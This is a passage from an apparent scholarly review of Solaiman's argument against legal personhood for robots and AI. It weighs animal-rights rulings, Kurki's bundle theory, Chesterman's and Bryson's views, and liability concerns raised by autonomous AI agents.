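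The ruling partly supports Solaiman, because DiFiore distinguished companies from animals on much the same ground, that companies are legal constructs through which human beings act. But it also weakens Solaiman's argument, which relied on Jaffe's view that the law treats everything as either a person or a thing. DiFiore wrote that animals are not persons but are not the equivalent of things either.

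The animal cases are also a poor guide to robots because the aims differ, a point Solaiman does not consider. Tommy's lawyers wanted a right for him and no duties, whereas Hallevy and Vladeck mainly want robots to be criminally liable or liable to pay compensation. A court that refuses to free a chimpanzee because the animal cannot bear duties has not decided whether a robot with a compensation fund could owe money.

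### Could the law do it, and should it?

Kurki treats legal personality as a bundle of separate rights, powers and responsibilities rather than as all or nothing. An infant has passive personhood, so she can own property, the law protects her body, and a representative can sue in her name. A competent adult also has active personhood, and so can make contracts unaided and be held responsible for wrongs. Solaiman's criteria of duties, awareness and choice describe active personhood fairly well, but they cannot be required of every legal person.

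On this view, a legislature could give an AI system only part of the bundle. For example, it could let the system own a fund and pay damages from it without protecting the system from deletion. It could also describe a robot as having rights without making it a person. Kurki discusses a Virginia law under which a delivery robot on a sidewalk has the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian, but doubts that this makes the robot a person, since a driver who ran it over would presumably owe compensation to its owner.

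Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. States have already recognised temples in India and a river in New Zealand as persons. Since a river has no awareness, it is hard to see how a lack of awareness could make a robot ineligible.

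Solaiman's conclusion is much better supported as a prediction about courts than as advice to legislatures. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, distinguish between what existing law already recognises and what a legislature should change. They expect courts to be reluctant to recognise AI as a person without legislation, unless AI systems have first exercised rights and filled social roles over a long period. Nearly all of Solaiman's evidence concerns existing law, since it consists of what judges have accepted and refused. It cannot settle what a parliament should do, so on that question Solaiman has to rely on the argument about incentives.

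That argument has held up well. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car were a person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, which might own nothing. Companies already shield their owners from some debts, though courts sometimes hold the owners liable anyway. Chesterman would rather impose strict duties of oversight, make code traceable and require financial security against harm. This is close to Solaiman's remedy, but Chesterman explains more about how to make it work.

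### How Joanna Bryson used the article

In a December 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson called the article brilliant and credited Solaiman with the argument that AI cannot be a legal person because suffering makes no sense in a well-designed AI system. Legal sanctions work on people because people mind losing time, money or status. Bryson argued that designers can isolate or remove anything they put into a well-designed system, so nothing in it could be aversive in the way that suffering is.

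Solaiman did not make this argument. The closest passages say that the law addresses its commands to rational beings capable of feeling and will, that fines on companies fall on their owners, and that other scholars doubt whether human punishments would work on robots. Bryson also reports that Solaiman answers "not yet" to the question of whether AI can suffer. Solaiman does say that robots are "yet to be competent", but that sentence is about legal personality. An update to the post also credits Solaiman with explaining that an idol can be a person because its worshippers suffer when somebody damages it, but Solaiman's explanation was that a manager acts for the idol.

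Later in 2017, Bryson and two law colleagues wrote an article responding to the European Union's interest in making robots legal persons. They praise Solaiman's review but reduce the three requirements to two: a legal person must be able to know and use its rights, and must be subject to the legal sanctions that ordinarily apply to humans. Solaiman mentions sanctions when explaining what a duty is, but does not make them a separate requirement.

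The three authors also reject much of Solaiman's reasoning, though they agree with his conclusion. They think legal personality is a fiction that a state can grant, in whole or in part, to almost anything, including a machine. They oppose granting it to robots because people would use robots to escape liability and victims would struggle to hold the robots to account. Solaiman's best-known readers thus replaced his claim that robots are ineligible with the claim that making them legal persons would do more harm than good, which is easier to defend.

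### Does the argument survive more capable machines?

Solaiman wrote mainly about industrial robots with some programmed self-control, and thought fully autonomous robots were a long way off. AI agents now complete long tasks by choosing their own steps, without a person approving each one. This change affects some parts of the argument much more than others.

The awareness requirement is the easiest to challenge. If it means being able to say what another party must do, current AI systems can meet it, since they can read a contract and list what each side owes. If it means conscious experience, AI may well fail, but so does a company. The people who run a company are conscious, but so is any manager a legislature could appoint for a robot. The reply to Hallevy about willed movement can also be challenged, because an agent that compares several plans and picks one does something at least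 similar to choosing, unlike a welding arm that repeats a programmed cycle.

An agent has only part of what it needs to perform duties. It has the practical ability, since it can follow an instruction to pay a supplier by Friday, but it has no money of its own because the law does not let it own any. Solaiman would be arguing in a circle if he used that lack of money as a reason to deny it legal personality.

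Other steps in the argument do not depend on how capable the machine is. The chimpanzees lost despite strong evidence of autonomy, so under *Lavery* greater autonomy would not make a robot a legal person. The incentive argument may even be stronger now, because a company that hands more work to AI agents has more to gain from shifting blame to them.

Chesterman thinks AI would deserve legal personality for its own sake only if it demonstrably experienced the world, felt obligation and could explain why it acted. Chesterman sees no evidence of consciousness in any current system. Chesterman describes one interim option in which AI systems could act for people in limited areas, such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name, and liability would stay with the people they act for. Solaiman could accept this arrangement and still deny that robots are legal persons.

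Solaiman's remedy needs more work, however. Its first step is to find the person at fault, which is harder when an agent chooses a harmful step that its maker did not program and its user did not request. More victims would then have to rely on the mandatory insurance, the part of the scheme that Solaiman explained least.
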